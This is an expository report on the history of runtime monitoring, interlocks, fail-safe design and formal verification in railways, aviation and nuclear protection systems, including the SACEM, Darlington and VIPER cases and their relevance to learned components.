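# Runtime monitoring and enforcement in safety-critical software: its history in aviation, railways and industrial control, and what it offers learned components

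## Safety-critical software and the two times at which it can be checked

Runtime monitoring means observing a system while it operates and checking whether a stated condition holds. Runtime enforcement also blocks, alters or replaces the system's actions to keep that condition true. Railways, aircraft and industrial plants used devices for both purposes before they used computers, and software has since taken over much of this work. Engineers who want to use neural networks to control vehicles and machines are now turning to monitoring and enforcement because older methods of establishing that a program is safe are poorly suited to such networks.

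A system is safety-critical if its failure could kill people, do significant damage to property or harm the environment (Goodloe, *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, 2016). Examples include aircraft, cars and medical devices. Under NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), software is safety-critical if it meets any one of five criteria: it causes or contributes to a hazardous condition; it controls or mitigates one; it controls safety-critical functions; it limits the damage after a hazardous event; or it detects a potentially hazardous state, reports it and takes corrective action. The last criterion describes a monitor, so a program whose only job is to catch another program's mistakes is itself safety-critical and must also be checked.

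A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to death, injury or serious damage. A train moving with a door open is in a hazardous state even if every passenger is sitting down. A safe state is a condition the system can stay in without danger. NASA requires every hazardous actuator to be in a non-hazardous position in a safe state, and allows a system to have more than one safe state. For a train, the obvious safe state is standing still with the brakes on. An aircraft in flight has no safe state that simple, which explains much of what aviation does differently.

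Reliability is different from safety. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents. Her example of a system that was reliable but unsafe is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft's landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious electrical signals, as expected. The onboard software interpreted the signals as touchdown, as its engineers understood it should, and shut down the descent engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their requirements and no part had failed, so more reliable parts would not have saved the lander.

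Safety and reliability can also conflict. A train that brakes at every doubtful sensor reading is safe but unreliable, and the owner of any monitor that can stop a system has to decide how much of one property to give up for the other.

### Before use and during use

Formal methods treat a program and its requirements as mathematical objects. The requirement becomes a specification, φ, usually a formula in some logic. A run of the system becomes a trace, τ, which is the sequence of states the system passes through. L(φ) is the set of all traces that satisfy φ. The kinds of checking differ in which traces they cover.

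A proof establishes that every trace the program can produce lies in L(φ), the set of traces that satisfy the specification φ. Model checking aims at the same conclusion by searching all the reachable states of a model of the program, and it either finds no violation or returns a trace that leads to one. Testing examines a finite set of traces chosen by the testers. All three can be done before the software enters service. Checking during use covers only the trace τ that the program is currently producing. Goodloe, Scott and Perez write this check as τ ∈ L(φ) in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* (2024).

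Testing, proof and runtime checks all have limits. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson cites an estimate of 10⁴⁰ possible states for TCAS, the system that warns airliners of collisions, so testers can check only a tiny fraction of them. It is also impractical to test software for long enough to show that it meets aviation's target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A proof covers every case at once, but Goodloe and colleagues concede that most software is too large for this and that the work requires very specialised people. A runtime check needs far less mathematics and takes place in the real environment with the real sensors, but it comes late, when there may be passengers aboard.

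Checks made before the software runs can be combined with checks made while it runs. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) suggests splitting a property that no monitor can enforce as a whole into smaller ones, some of which a monitor can enforce. Developers who know which ones these are can try to prove the rest in advance.

### One door, checked four ways

Take a train with a single door and the requirement that the door stays shut while the train moves.

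In a test, the testers might run the train at 30 km/h, press the door button, and see the door stay shut. This shows only that the door stays shut at that speed and in the state the software was in at the time. Each further run can add one more case.

A proof can reduce the train to two facts, whether it is moving and whether its door is open. That makes four states, one of which (moving, open) is the hazard. The controller opens the door only if the train is stopped, and lets the train start only if the door is shut. The train begins stopped with its door shut. If the door opens, the only possible next event is that it shuts. If the train starts, the only possible next event is that it stops. No path reaches the hazard, and a model checker would report this after visiting three states. Without the rule about starting, it would return a two-step counterexample in which the door opens and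 then the train starts.

There is a hole in this proof. The model lets events happen only one at a time. Suppose a passenger presses the door button in the same instant as the driver applies power. The train is stopped, so the door may open; the door is shut, so the train may start; and the next state is the hazard. Whether the real electronics permit this is a question about the electronics, and no amount of work on the model will answer it. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, writes the general pattern as

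A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

which means that if the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, the design S satisfies the requirement R. Engineers can establish the implication in advance. Whether the assumptions hold on a particular day is a matter for observation, and Rushby expects violated assumptions to be the main source of failure in certified software. He would have monitors check the assumptions as well as the requirement, where that is possible (sometimes it isn't).

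A monitor for the door reads the speed sensor and the door switch many times a second and raises an alarm if the train is moving with the door open. It needs no model of the controller. If the sensors work, it would detect the open door whether the cause was the simultaneous commands, a broken latch or a fault nobody had anticipated. But it raises the alarm only after the door has opened, so safety then depends on the response.

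*Report 31/2007* (2007), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes how a door came open on a train from London to Sheffield just north of Kettering in June 2006. The train detected the open door and braked automatically, but the driver, faced with ambiguous indications in his cab, at first overrode the brake. The train stopped six miles beyond Kettering station, and nobody was hurt. RAIB recommended changes to the algorithm that controlled the door and to the procedures for specifying and verifying train and door software before use.

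An enforcer sits between the controls and the machinery. On a train, one enforcer can discard any command to open the doors while the train is moving, and another can withhold power from the motors while a door is open. Enforcers can't prevent hazards that bypass the actions they block. For example, a door can still open on a moving train if its latch breaks, because there is no command to discard. People can also switch an enforcer off. RAIB's *Report 06/2019* (2019) describes a London Underground train whose doors opened at a station without any command, probably because faults elsewhere had overloaded the control system. The operator bypassed the circuit that prevents departure with doors open, without noticing that some doors were still open, and the train ran to the next station at up to 62 km/h with about 30 people on board.

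There are good reasons to have switches that override an enforcer. *Engineering a Safer World* gives two constraints on automated train doors. They must not open unless the train is stopped at a platform, and they must open anywhere in an emergency evacuation. An enforcer that always upholds the first constraint will violate the second when passengers have to evacuate away from a platform.

All four methods take the requirement as given, but the most serious problem can be in the requirement itself. At Hayes & Harlington station in July 2015, a passenger put her hand into a closing door, expecting it to reopen, and it shut on her hand. A light in the cab indicated that the doors were closed and locked, so the driver applied power, and the train dragged her for about 19 metres, according to RAIB's *Report 12/2016* (2016). The driver and other staff had believed that the interlock would detect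 a hand, according to the summary in RAIB's *Passenger trapped in doors and dragged at Wood Street station*. After a similar accident at Bushey in 2018, the maintainer tested the doors and found that they reopened as required for an object of the defined dimensions, but RAIB had already found that doors of this kind can register as closed and locked around a wrist. The Hayes & Harlington train met the requirement "moving only if closed and locked" the whole time, so a test, a proof, a monitor and an enforcer built on that requirement would all have passed it.

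Leveson writes in Communications of the ACM that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has examined over some forty years came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. She concludes that formal verification would have prevented none of them. However, accident files contain only the errors that earlier checking missed, and Rushby says the processes used for flight-critical software are very effective at making code match its requirements. Leveson's findings are what one would expect if verification removes most coding errors but leaves bad requirements untouched.

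On either reading, a monitor built from the software's own detailed requirements will repeat the mistakes in them. Rushby therefore wants the monitored properties to come from the safety analysis of the whole system, as does Goodloe.

### What to call it

The vocabulary for checking during use is unsettled. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of preliminary recommendations from NASA, remark that the literature uses three of the main terms interchangeably, and then fix them as follows:

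- *Runtime monitoring* is the observation of an executing system, its functions or its environment.
- *Runtime verification* is monitoring in which the monitor's response is the result of a verification procedure applied to its inputs as they arrive. (Having made the distinction, Brat and Pai mostly treat the two as synonyms.)
- *Runtime assurance* is monitoring together with one or more functions that it triggers, such as a warning, a shutdown or a switch to a backup.

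Runtime enforcement, which is not on their list, comes from a more theoretical literature. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) distinguishes it sharply from verification. A verification monitor gives a verdict without changing the system's behaviour, whereas an enforcer wraps around the system and suppresses or inserts events so that incorrect behaviour never reaches the outside. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) also allows the enforcer to replace events, and warns that a monitor may be unable to enforce a property that an outside input can violate.

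Not everyone uses the terms this way, even within NASA. Goodloe and colleagues count steering the system into a safe state as part of runtime verification, whereas Brat and Pai would call it runtime assurance. A device's connections are therefore a better guide to what it does than the term used for it.

A runtime assurance system usually has a capable component whose safety nobody has established, a simpler component that engineers have verified, a monitor, and a switch. Brat and Pai call the capable component the complex function. This report uses the plainer term "primary controller", and "backup controller" for the simpler component that takes over from it. The backup has to keep the system safe but need not do everything the primary does.

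### Where the ideas came from

Four groups arrived at versions of this arrangement for different reasons. Protection and signalling engineers wanted to make dangerous actions physically impossible, or to shut a plant down in time. Fault-tolerance engineers wanted a computer to keep working after one of its parts or programs failed. Security researchers wanted to confine untrusted programs and, like verification researchers, asked which properties such confinement can guarantee. Control theorists wanted to limit what a controller could do to a physical process without giving up the controller's performance. The groups came together slowly, and by Leveson's account software, with few exceptions, did not directly control safety-critical systems until about 1980. Rushby, the source of many of the dates below, notes that a fallback idea adopted in control software in 2001 resembles one from the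 fault-tolerance work of the 1970s.

| Date | Development | Community |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-19th century | Railway engineers link signals and points mechanically, so that a signaller cannot set conflicting routes | Signalling |
| 1972 | A US Air Force study introduces the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use protected data | Security |
| 1976 | Anderson and Kerr describe recovery blocks in action: a program tests its own result and falls back on an alternative routine if the test fails | Fault tolerance |
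| 1986 | Rushby, at a symposium in Glasgow, analyses which safety guarantees a small trusted kernel can give | Security and verification |
| 1989 | Ramadge and Wonham set out the control of discrete event systems, in which a computed supervisor restricts what a system may do | Control theory |
| 1990s | The Simplex architecture pairs an untrusted controller with a trusted one and a switch | Control theory and fault tolerance |
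| 1992 | DO-178B, the guidance for airborne software, asks for more rigour where failure would do more harm | Certification |
| 2000 | Schneider characterises the security policies that a monitor can enforce; they are all safety properties, which forbid something bad from ever happening | Security |
| 2008 | Work begins on Copilot, a NASA-funded tool that generates monitors from specifications | Verification |
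| 2021 | ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard, covers runtime assurance for complex aircraft functions | Certification |

### Components without written rules

A learned component is a part of a system, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a person wrote. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights, often millions of them, until its outputs fit the training data well enough.

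Conventional certification is hard to apply to neural networks. Under DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, developers document a trail from each requirement down to the object code, so that a reviewer can find out why any piece of the program is there. No single weight in a network exists to satisfy a requirement. A reviewer can read the code that applies the weights, but that code may be identical in a network that brakes for pedestrians and in one that does not. According to Goodloe, the difficulty is that the verification of avionics relies heavily on predictability, which a system lacks when its behaviour depends on what it has learned.

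A monitor avoids part of this problem because it needs a requirement only for what the component does, not how it does it. Somebody still has to write that requirement. Goodloe gives the example "do not hit a pedestrian", which any driver understands but no monitor can evaluate as written. He then tries a more exact version, that the car should keep five metres from any object in its path, and asks whether that is what the expert wanted. Under that rule, the car could not pull up close behind another car at a red light.

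## Interlocks and shutdown functions: forcing a safe state

The oldest runtime enforcers are mechanical. An interlock is a mechanism that makes an action impossible unless stated conditions hold. Railways came to need interlocks after they changed how they controlled signals and points (the movable rails that direct a train onto one of two tracks). A signalman originally had to walk between them, so to save labour, railways brought the levers together in a raised cabin and connected them to the track with rods and wires. Calvert (2004) explains in *Principles of Interlocking* that the signalman could then easily pull the wrong lever and could no longer see whether distant points had closed properly.

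Engineers developed railway interlocking in stages. In 1843, Charles Hutton Gregory arranged the signal pedals at a London junction so that pressing one obstructed the others. This prevented conflicting signals but did not include the points. John Saxby's frame of 1856 included the points, but moved them at the same time as the signals. In 1859, a government inspector refused to approve the junction at Willesden until the railway interlocked its points and signals, and Austin Chambers devised a frame in which the points had to move first. The Science Museum's *Model of Chambers' Signal Interlocking Frame* represents the version he patented in 1860. In that version, signals cannot clear until the points are in the correct position, and conflicting signals cannot clear together.

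### A junction with five levers

Calvert works through the example of a small junction where a branch leaves a main line. Lever 5 moves the points. For a train approaching the fork, lever 1 clears the signal to go straight on and lever 2 clears the signal to take the branch. For trains coming the other way, lever 3 clears the signal from the main line and lever 4 clears the signal from the branch. A lever is "normal" when it stands back in the frame and "reversed" when the signalman has pulled it. When every lever is normal, all the signals show stop and the points are set for the main line.

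| Lever reversed | Levers it locks normal | Levers it locks reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (main line, outward) | 2, 3, 4, 5 | none |
| 2 (branch, outward) | 3, 4 | 5 |
| 3 (main line, inward) | 5 | none |
| 4 (branch, inward) | none | 5 |

Five levers with two positions each have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the locking permits six of them. While all the signals show stop, the points can lie either way. With the points normal, the signalman can clear either signal 1 or signal 3, but not both. With the points reversed, he can clear either signal 2 or signal 4, but not both. The locking physically prevents the other 26 combinations. Clearing signals 3 and 4 together could let two trains meet at the points. The table has no entry locking lever 3 against lever 4 because signal 3 already requires the points normal and signal 4 requires them reversed.

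Every locking rule applies in both directions. If reversing lever 1 locks lever 5 in its normal position, the two can never both be reversed, so reversing lever 5 must lock lever 1 in its normal position. The signalman therefore cannot clear signal 1 while the points are set for the branch, and cannot move the points once he has cleared the signal.

The usual hardware was tappet locking, which James Deakin of Stevens & Sons invented in 1870. Each lever slides a notched metal blade. As the blade moves, the sloping side of its notch pushes a wedge sideways into the notch of another blade, locking that blade in place. If the other blade has no notch in line with the wedge, the wedge cannot move and blocks the first lever.

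Timing matters here, as it did for the train door that opened just as the driver applied power. If the locking takes effect only after a lever has travelled some distance, a signalman can start two conflicting levers together. Because of this weakness, a determined attempt to pull two levers at once could defeat the interlocking machine installed at Spuyten Duyvil, New York, in 1875. Well-designed lever frames complete all the locking in the first part of a lever's movement and release other levers only in the last part. Some locked even earlier, using the catch handle that the signalman had to squeeze before the lever could move.

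These mechanisms constrain the levers, but the points may not move when their lever does. The signalling guide *Mechanical locking* gives the principle that the system never relies on a lever's position as proof that equipment on the ground has moved. On facing points, where the track divides ahead of the train, a bolt fits into a bar between the movable rails only if the rails have closed fully to one side or the other. The bolt cannot withdraw until a long bar beside the rail rises, which cannot happen while a wheel is in the way. If the rod to the points breaks, however, the bolt can still slide out and back into the same hole while the signalman believes that the points have moved. Engineers therefore also ran the signal's wire through a lock attached to the points, so that the signal would not clear unless the points were in the expected position.

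### Armagh and the brake that applies itself

On 12 June 1889, an excursion train full of Sunday school children stalled near the top of a hill outside Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The staff decided to take it over the summit in two parts, so they uncoupled the last ten vehicles and left them on a 1 in 75 slope, held by a hand brake and some stones. The front part rolled back slightly before starting and bumped the rear part, which ran about a mile and a half down the hill into the next train. The official report, reproduced in Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002), counted 78 deaths by early July.

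The driver of the excursion train could brake every vehicle by creating a vacuum in a pipe, but the brake was not automatic. It stopped working on the rear vehicles as soon as the staff parted the pipe. In an automatic vacuum brake, the vacuum holds the brakes off, so parting the pipe applies them. The inspector concluded that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision. He also tested a similar train on the hill and found that the hand brake on the rear carriage could hold all ten vehicles if fully applied. The equipment was therefore adequate if nobody made a mistake. According to Hansard's *Great Northern of Ireland Railway Company*, the responsible minister confirmed that an inspector had recommended the automatic brake to the same company eleven years earlier, after a similar collision.

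Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* the same year. The Act let the Board of Trade order a railway to adopt any of three measures: the block system, which keeps trains apart by allowing only one at a time into each section of track; the interlocking of points and signals; and continuous brakes on passenger trains. The brake had to be "self-applying in the event of any failure in the continuity of its action".

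### Failing towards stop

That clause describes fail-safe design, in which a failure puts the system into its safe state. Electrical signalling does this with a relay, a switch worked by an electromagnet. *Use of Signalling Relays* (2018), a report by the International Union of Railways (UIC), explains how it works. Current in a coil attracts a piece of iron, the armature, which closes a set of contacts. When the current falls below a certain value, gravity or a spring pulls the armature back and the contacts open. Engineers run the circuit for a proceed signal through these contacts, so a broken wire or a dead battery has the same effect as an order to stop.

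Track circuits, in use since 1872, detect trains by the loss of a current. The current flows along one rail, through a relay and back along the other rail. When a train arrives, its wheels and axles connect the rails and the current bypasses the relay, which drops and marks the track as occupied. The relay also drops if the battery fails, so the signals then show an empty track as occupied. The Ministry of Transport's *Requirements for Passenger Lines and Recommendations for Goods Lines* (1928) directed British railways to design every signal to show danger if its mechanism failed.

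A relay can also fail in the dangerous direction. Lightning can weld its contacts together, and leftover magnetism can hold the armature up after the current has gone. UIC describes two remedies. In one type of relay, the contacts contain carbon, which makes them practically impossible to weld, and a heavy armature helps to pull them apart. The other type may weld, so the surrounding circuit has to test that the relay has dropped before it allows the next operation. The contacts are mechanically linked so that those that close when the relay is up can't be closed at the same time as those that close when it is down. A closed "down" contact therefore shows that every "up" contact is open. The test typically requires 20% to 50% more contacts.

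Microprocessors are harder to make fail-safe. Ricci (1998), in *Safety, availability and capacity of electronic interlocking*, lists what the method needs: components whose ways of failing are known, a safe condition to fall into, and an arrangement in which no failure can permit more than a healthy system would. A relay usually drops when it fails, but a microprocessor has too many combinations of failures for anyone to list, and a wrong bit can as easily mean "proceed" as "stop". Railways that adopted electronic interlocking, beginning with Gothenburg in 1978, mostly turned to duplicated hardware or software whose outputs a comparator checks before acting on them. (How engineers proved such software correct is the subject of the next section.)

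Ricci also points out that when an interlocking fails safe, the trains stop and staff do some of its work by hand until someone repairs it. Their mistakes can then create the hazard that the interlocking was meant to prevent.

### Taking the brake from the driver

An interlocking restricts the signalman but does not control the driver, who may miss a red signal or approach it too fast. The British requirements of 1928 addressed speed by specifying that the warning signal stand far enough before the stop signal for a train at the highest authorised speed to stop between them. This distance was enough only if the driver noticed the warning signal and braked.

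Automatic train protection checks that the driver is slowing down. Equipment on the train receives the distance to the next stopping point and the speed limits on the way. It measures the train's speed many times a second and compares it with the highest speed from which the train could still stop in the remaining distance. If the train exceeds this speed by a small margin, the equipment warns the driver, and if the driver does not respond, it applies the brakes. In a fail-safe design, it also applies them when it loses the information it needs.

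The driver keeps control as long as the train stays within the limit. Like the monitor on the train door, the equipment reacts to the danger whatever its cause. But its designers have to assume poor braking, such as on wet rails, so it sometimes stops a train that the driver could have stopped in time. More cautious assumptions also force trains to run further apart.

### Reactors and chemical plants

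A protection system is separate from other systems, and its only task is to bring a plant or vehicle to a safe state on demand. In a nuclear reactor, this action is called a trip. Instruments measure quantities such as the neutron level and the pressure, temperature and flow of the coolant. In a pressurised-water reactor, a common type of power reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. If enough readings pass their limits, the protection system cuts the current and the rods fall into the core, where they absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction within seconds. As with the signalling relay, gravity produces the safe action when power is lost. Designers often require two channels out of four to agree, so that a single faulty instrument can neither cause a trip nor prevent one.

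Chemical plants use safety instrumented systems, which consist of sensors, a logic unit and final elements such as valves. Suppose a vessel contains a reaction that gives off heat, and a cooling fault makes the pressure rise by half a bar per second. The vessel can withstand 20 bar and the system trips at 15 bar, which leaves ten seconds. The sensor takes one second to register the change, the logic unit takes another to process the reading, and the valve on the feed pipe takes four seconds to close. By then the pressure has reached 18 bar. The material already inside keeps reacting after the valve closes, so the system succeeds only if that material adds less than 2 bar. A faster logic unit would help little, since the valve causes most of the delay.

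The valve is fail-safe. Compressed air holds it open against a spring, and the logic unit supplies the current that keeps the air in. Cutting the current releases the air, and the spring closes the valve.

The protection system has its own pressure sensor and valve, although the plant's ordinary control system already has both, because a fault in the control system often creates the danger. If the control system's sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller keeps feeding the vessel, and a protection system that shared the sensor would not detect the problem. Engineers also adjust the control system often to improve production, and each change could disturb a safety function built into it. A separate system can stay small, and its owners can restrict who may alter it.

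Operators soon notice if the control valve jams, because it moves all day. The shutdown valve may stand open for years, so a jam stays hidden until somebody tests the valve or the plant needs it. Suppose the shutdown valve jams on average once in 50 years and staff test it every year. A jam then stays hidden for half a year on average, so the probability that the valve is jammed at a random moment is about 1/50 × 1/2, or 1%. Engineers call this the probability of failure on demand. Testing twice as often halves it, if the test reveals every jam. The international standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 grade protection systems partly by this probability.

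### When stopping is not safe

Interlocks, train protection, reactor trips and plant shutdowns all depend on three conditions: a safe state exists, the system can reach it in time, and the danger can be detected from a few measurable quantities. A train approaching a red signal on level, open track meets all three. It is safe when stationary, it has room to stop, and its speed and distance to the signal describe the danger almost completely.

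The Armagh train had already stopped when the disaster began. A train stopped on a slope of 1 in 75 is safe only while something holds it, and an automatic brake would have held the Armagh train more securely. Without friction, vehicles released there would reach about 90 km/h in a mile and a half; the inspector put their actual speed at about 64 km/h. Many of the carriage doors were also locked on both sides, a common practice to stop children opening them on the move. The inspector thought this safety measure had very probably kept some passengers from escaping while the vehicles were still moving slowly.

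Stopping a burning train in a tunnel leaves the passengers in the smoke, so if the train can keep moving, a better safe state is to be stopped outside the tunnel or at a station with exits. A train three kilometres from the exit can get out in three minutes at 60 km/h, but it needs working motors and released brakes for that time, and a fail-safe design applies the brakes if the fire burns through a brake pipe. The right choice also depends on where the fire is, how fast it is growing and which way the air is moving, none of which a smoke detector measures. Railways can let drivers override a passenger's emergency brake in a tunnel, but the driver then has to judge these conditions without instruments that measure them.

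Shutting down some plants is itself risky. If a power cut stops the feed to a vessel but also stops its stirrer and cooling pump, the material inside can keep heating up. Designers therefore choose the safe state of each part separately. Springs close the feed valve and open the cooling-water valve when the power fails, but the pump needs an emergency power supply to keep running.

Nuclear reactors have this difficulty on a larger scale. After a trip, radioactive material in the fuel continues to produce heat, at first about 6% of full power and still more than 1% an hour later. In a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, the cooling system must initially remove about 180 megawatts. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the operating reactors tripped as designed when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out most of the power for cooling, and three reactor cores melted.

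## Proving the protection software: railways and a nuclear station

In the 1980s, engineers began to replace the relays and fixed circuits in protection systems with software. Because tests cannot cover every case, software that stops trains and shuts down reactors became one of the main kinds of software on which industry tried program proof. It suited the proof methods of the time because it was fairly small and engineers could state much of its job in short rules, such as "brake if the train exceeds its speed limit".

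### SACEM: closer trains in Paris

Line A of the RER, the express railway that crosses Paris, was badly overloaded. SACEM, an automatic train protection system, let the line's operators cut the interval between trains from 150 to 120 seconds, which raised capacity from 24 to 30 trains an hour and avoided the need to build another line. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), who interviewed SACEM's developers, report in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* that it was also the first French railway system whose software had a safety-critical role.

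The software had about 15,000 lines, of which about 9,000 were safety-critical. Pierre Chapront of GEC Alsthom, the lead manufacturer, thought that safety would require exhaustive testing, which was impossible. He turned to a method of proof devised by the computer scientist Tony Hoare, which uses statements of the form

{P} S {Q}

This means that if condition P holds before the program S runs, and S finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards. Suppose a program subtracts a train's braking distance b from the gap g to the train ahead, and stores the result as the margin m:

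{g ≥ b} m := g − b {m ≥ 0}

The proof replaces m in the final condition with the expression the program assigns to it. The condition becomes g − b ≥ 0, which follows from g ≥ b. The SACEM engineers wrote such conditions by hand for each procedure and proved 132 procedures.

A proof of this kind is worth little if Q is the wrong condition. RATP, the Paris transport authority, worried that the conditions used in the validation were being copied from the code, so it asked for a further check. Engineers specified the critical functions again using the B method, then a new technique devised by Jean-Raymond Abrial, and compared the new specifications with the conditions they had already proved. They found 15 to 20 differences. Dehbonei and Mejia, who worked for GEC Alsthom, write in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (1994) that the new conditions were more adequate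 and more complete.

The formal work took 120,000 hours, or about 13 hours per line of verified code. It did not reduce the amount of testing. SACEM entered service in August 1988 and reached the two-minute interval in May 1989.

*25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) reports that trials on the line revealed unsafe behaviour after the planned tests had ended, and that the proofs allowed engineers to fix safety-related bugs that the tests had missed. It adds that nobody had detected any unsafe behaviour in 26 years of operation. Bonvoisin was a manager at RATP, which had promoted these methods for decades. Because SACEM also went through simulation, fault analysis and testing, the operating record can't show how much the proofs contributed, and the bugs that the tests missed are better evidence for them.

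### A check code for the hardware

A proof about source code assumes that the computer executes the code correctly. A memory fault can change a number, and a faulty processor can fetch the wrong variable or skip an instruction. SACEM's developers built the vital coded processor to deal with these faults. It attaches a check code to the data and carries it through each computation.

For example, a program could multiply every number by 97 before using it, so that 5 becomes 485 and 7 becomes 679. Their sum is 1,164, which is 97 × 12. If a fault flips one bit and turns the sum into 1,166, dividing by 97 leaves a remainder of 2, which reveals the error. About one random error in 97 would still go undetected, so a real system needs a much larger multiplier.

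This code alone would not detect that the processor had fetched the wrong variable, since every coded value is a multiple of 97. Each variable therefore also has a signature, a fixed number added to its coded value. If the first variable has a signature of 10 and the second a signature of 20, their coded values become 495 and 699. The sum, 1,194, leaves the expected remainder of 30 when divided by 97. If the processor fetches a third variable with a signature of 40 instead of the second, the remainder is 50. Adding the current computing cycle's number also exposes values left over from an earlier cycle.

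Before the train runs, a tool computes from the source code the signature each result should have. While the train runs, a separate circuit checks the signatures and withholds the permissive output if one is wrong, so the train brakes. The coded processor is thus a runtime monitor whose specification is the program itself. Rushby relates it to monitors that compare a program's path through its code with the paths seen during testing.

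According to the magazine Le Rail (2021), the coded processor guarantees that the program runs as its source code specifies, while the B method protects the source code against design and coding errors. If a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus sign, the tool calculates signatures for addition and the processor passes the check. Only the proof or a good test would catch the error. The coded processor itself also has to be validated, and at RATP this was done only by testing, according to Craigen and colleagues.

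### Darlington: comparing the code with a table

The Darlington nuclear station, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two independent shutdown systems. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core. The other injects gadolinium nitrate, which also absorbs neutrons, into the liquid that surrounds the fuel channels. These shutdown systems were the first nuclear safety systems in Canada to rely on software. The rod system had about 7,000 lines of Fortran, and the injection system had about 13,000 lines of Pascal. Together they also had 6,000 lines of assembly language.

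The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had no objection to the idea in 1982, but by 1987 it could not tell from the documents whether the software met its requirements. It hired David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Queen's University in Ontario, who concluded that nobody could review the software properly in its existing form and recommended a redesign. The utility, Ontario Hydro, refused because the code had a good history and a rewrite might introduce new errors. In January 1989, with the two sides at an impasse, Parnas proposed a systematic inspection instead.

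*Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes how the inspection divided the work among several teams. The developers wrote the required behaviour as tables. A team of analysts produced a table for each part of the code, showing how its outputs depended on its inputs. Another team, independent of the analysts, compared the two sets of tables.

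Take a program that trips a reactor when a pressure p reaches 15 bar and clears the trip signal when p falls below 14 bar. Between those values it leaves the signal as it was, so that a small fluctuation does not switch it on and off. The programmer has written the code as follows: calculate margin = 15 − p; if the margin is below 0, set the trip; if the margin is above 1, clear it; otherwise leave it alone. To write the table for this code, an analyst eliminates the intermediate variable. "Margin below 0" becomes "p above 15", and "margin above 1" becomes "p below 14". The comparison then looks like this:

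| Pressure p (bar) | Trip signal required | Trip signal produced by the code |
|---|---|---|
| p < 14 | off | off |
| 14 ≤ p < 15 | unchanged | unchanged |
| p = 15 | on | unchanged |
| p > 15 | on | on |

The code is wrong at exactly 15 bar. A tester who tried 13, 14.5 and 16 bar would have missed the error, but the table shows it because its rows cover every possible pressure exactly once. Someone still has to decide whether the error matters, and at Darlington that was the job of the utility's safety engineers.

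The process was slow with real code. Craigen and colleagues report that it took about 35 person-years, with up to 30 people involved at one time. The analysts worked by hand and drew up the tables in Microsoft Excel. The specifications, code and proofs for each shutdown system filled 25 three-inch binders. Wassyng, a contractor on the comparison, was hired for six weeks and stayed for nearly ten months.

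The verification cost about 4 million Canadian dollars, a quarter of the cost of the shutdown computers. The problems with the software also delayed the licence by at least two or three months, and each month cost Ontario Hydro 20 million dollars in interest. The utility had expected to save about 1 million dollars by using computers.

The regulator allowed the station to run at full power in February 1990, but required Ontario Hydro to redesign the software eventually. It considered the code safe to run but too hard to change, since any change might mean repeating the whole inspection. For the new version, engineers wrote both the requirements and the design as tables, which let them check the design against the requirements and then the code against the design. According to Lawford and Wassyng, they verified most of the functional requirements with PVS, a program that helps construct and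 check proofs. The regulator then examined one slice of the software in detail. Since the developers could not know which slice it would choose, they had to prepare all of them equally well.

### Who had to be convinced

The people at Darlington disagreed about what the inspection had achieved. Dominic Chan, who led the formal specification of the rod system, thought writing the requirements mathematically had made them clearer, but that the proofs did little beyond convincing the regulator. Rick Hohendorf, who led the work on the code tables, valued the proofs because they forced people outside the development group to read the code closely. The developers said the inspection had found no safety-related problems and the software would have been good enough without formal methods. Parnas said the review had found a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documents, that earlier tests and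 reviews had missed.

The people involved disagreed on whether to call the work a proof. It began as a proposal for a walk-through, became a guided inspection and ended, in the view of the regulator's reviewer Richard Taylor, close to a proof. Taylor redid many of the proofs himself and questioned Ontario Hydro when his results differed. Parnas would have preferred to compare the tables by inspection based on a formal model rather than by proof. He later wrote that inspectors need a systematic procedure based on a mathematical model to be confident that they have considered every case (Parnas, 1994, *Inspection of safety-critical software using program-function tables*).

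The same question led to a lawsuit over a microprocessor called VIPER. Researchers at a British Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern designed VIPER in the 1980s for safety-critical uses and kept it simple so that they could verify it. They described it at several levels, from a specification of what each instruction should do down to the logic gates. Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used a theorem prover to show that the level below the specification agreed with it. She then completed part of the proof for the next level down. For the gates, the designers relied on a form of simulation.

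The laboratory and the companies selling VIPER nevertheless promoted it as a proven design. Cohn warned that a proof can relate one description of a chip to another, but cannot show that a description matches the physical chip or what its users want. Two American specialists who reviewed the work for NASA concluded that the evidence for the design was mostly simulation and informal checking. In 1991, Charter Technologies, which was licensed to sell VIPER, sued the ministry over the claims about proof. The ministry contested the case, but Charter went into liquidation before a court could hear it.

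The sociologist Donald MacKenzie tells this story in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). He and two colleagues had predicted in 1987 that a court would one day have to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. MacKenzie distinguishes two meanings of "proof". To a logician, a formal proof is a sequence of formulas in which each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. Most mathematicians use the word for an argument that convinces other mathematicians, and they leave out steps a competent reader could fill in. An argument about VIPER might therefore be a proof in the mathematicians' sense but not in the logician's.

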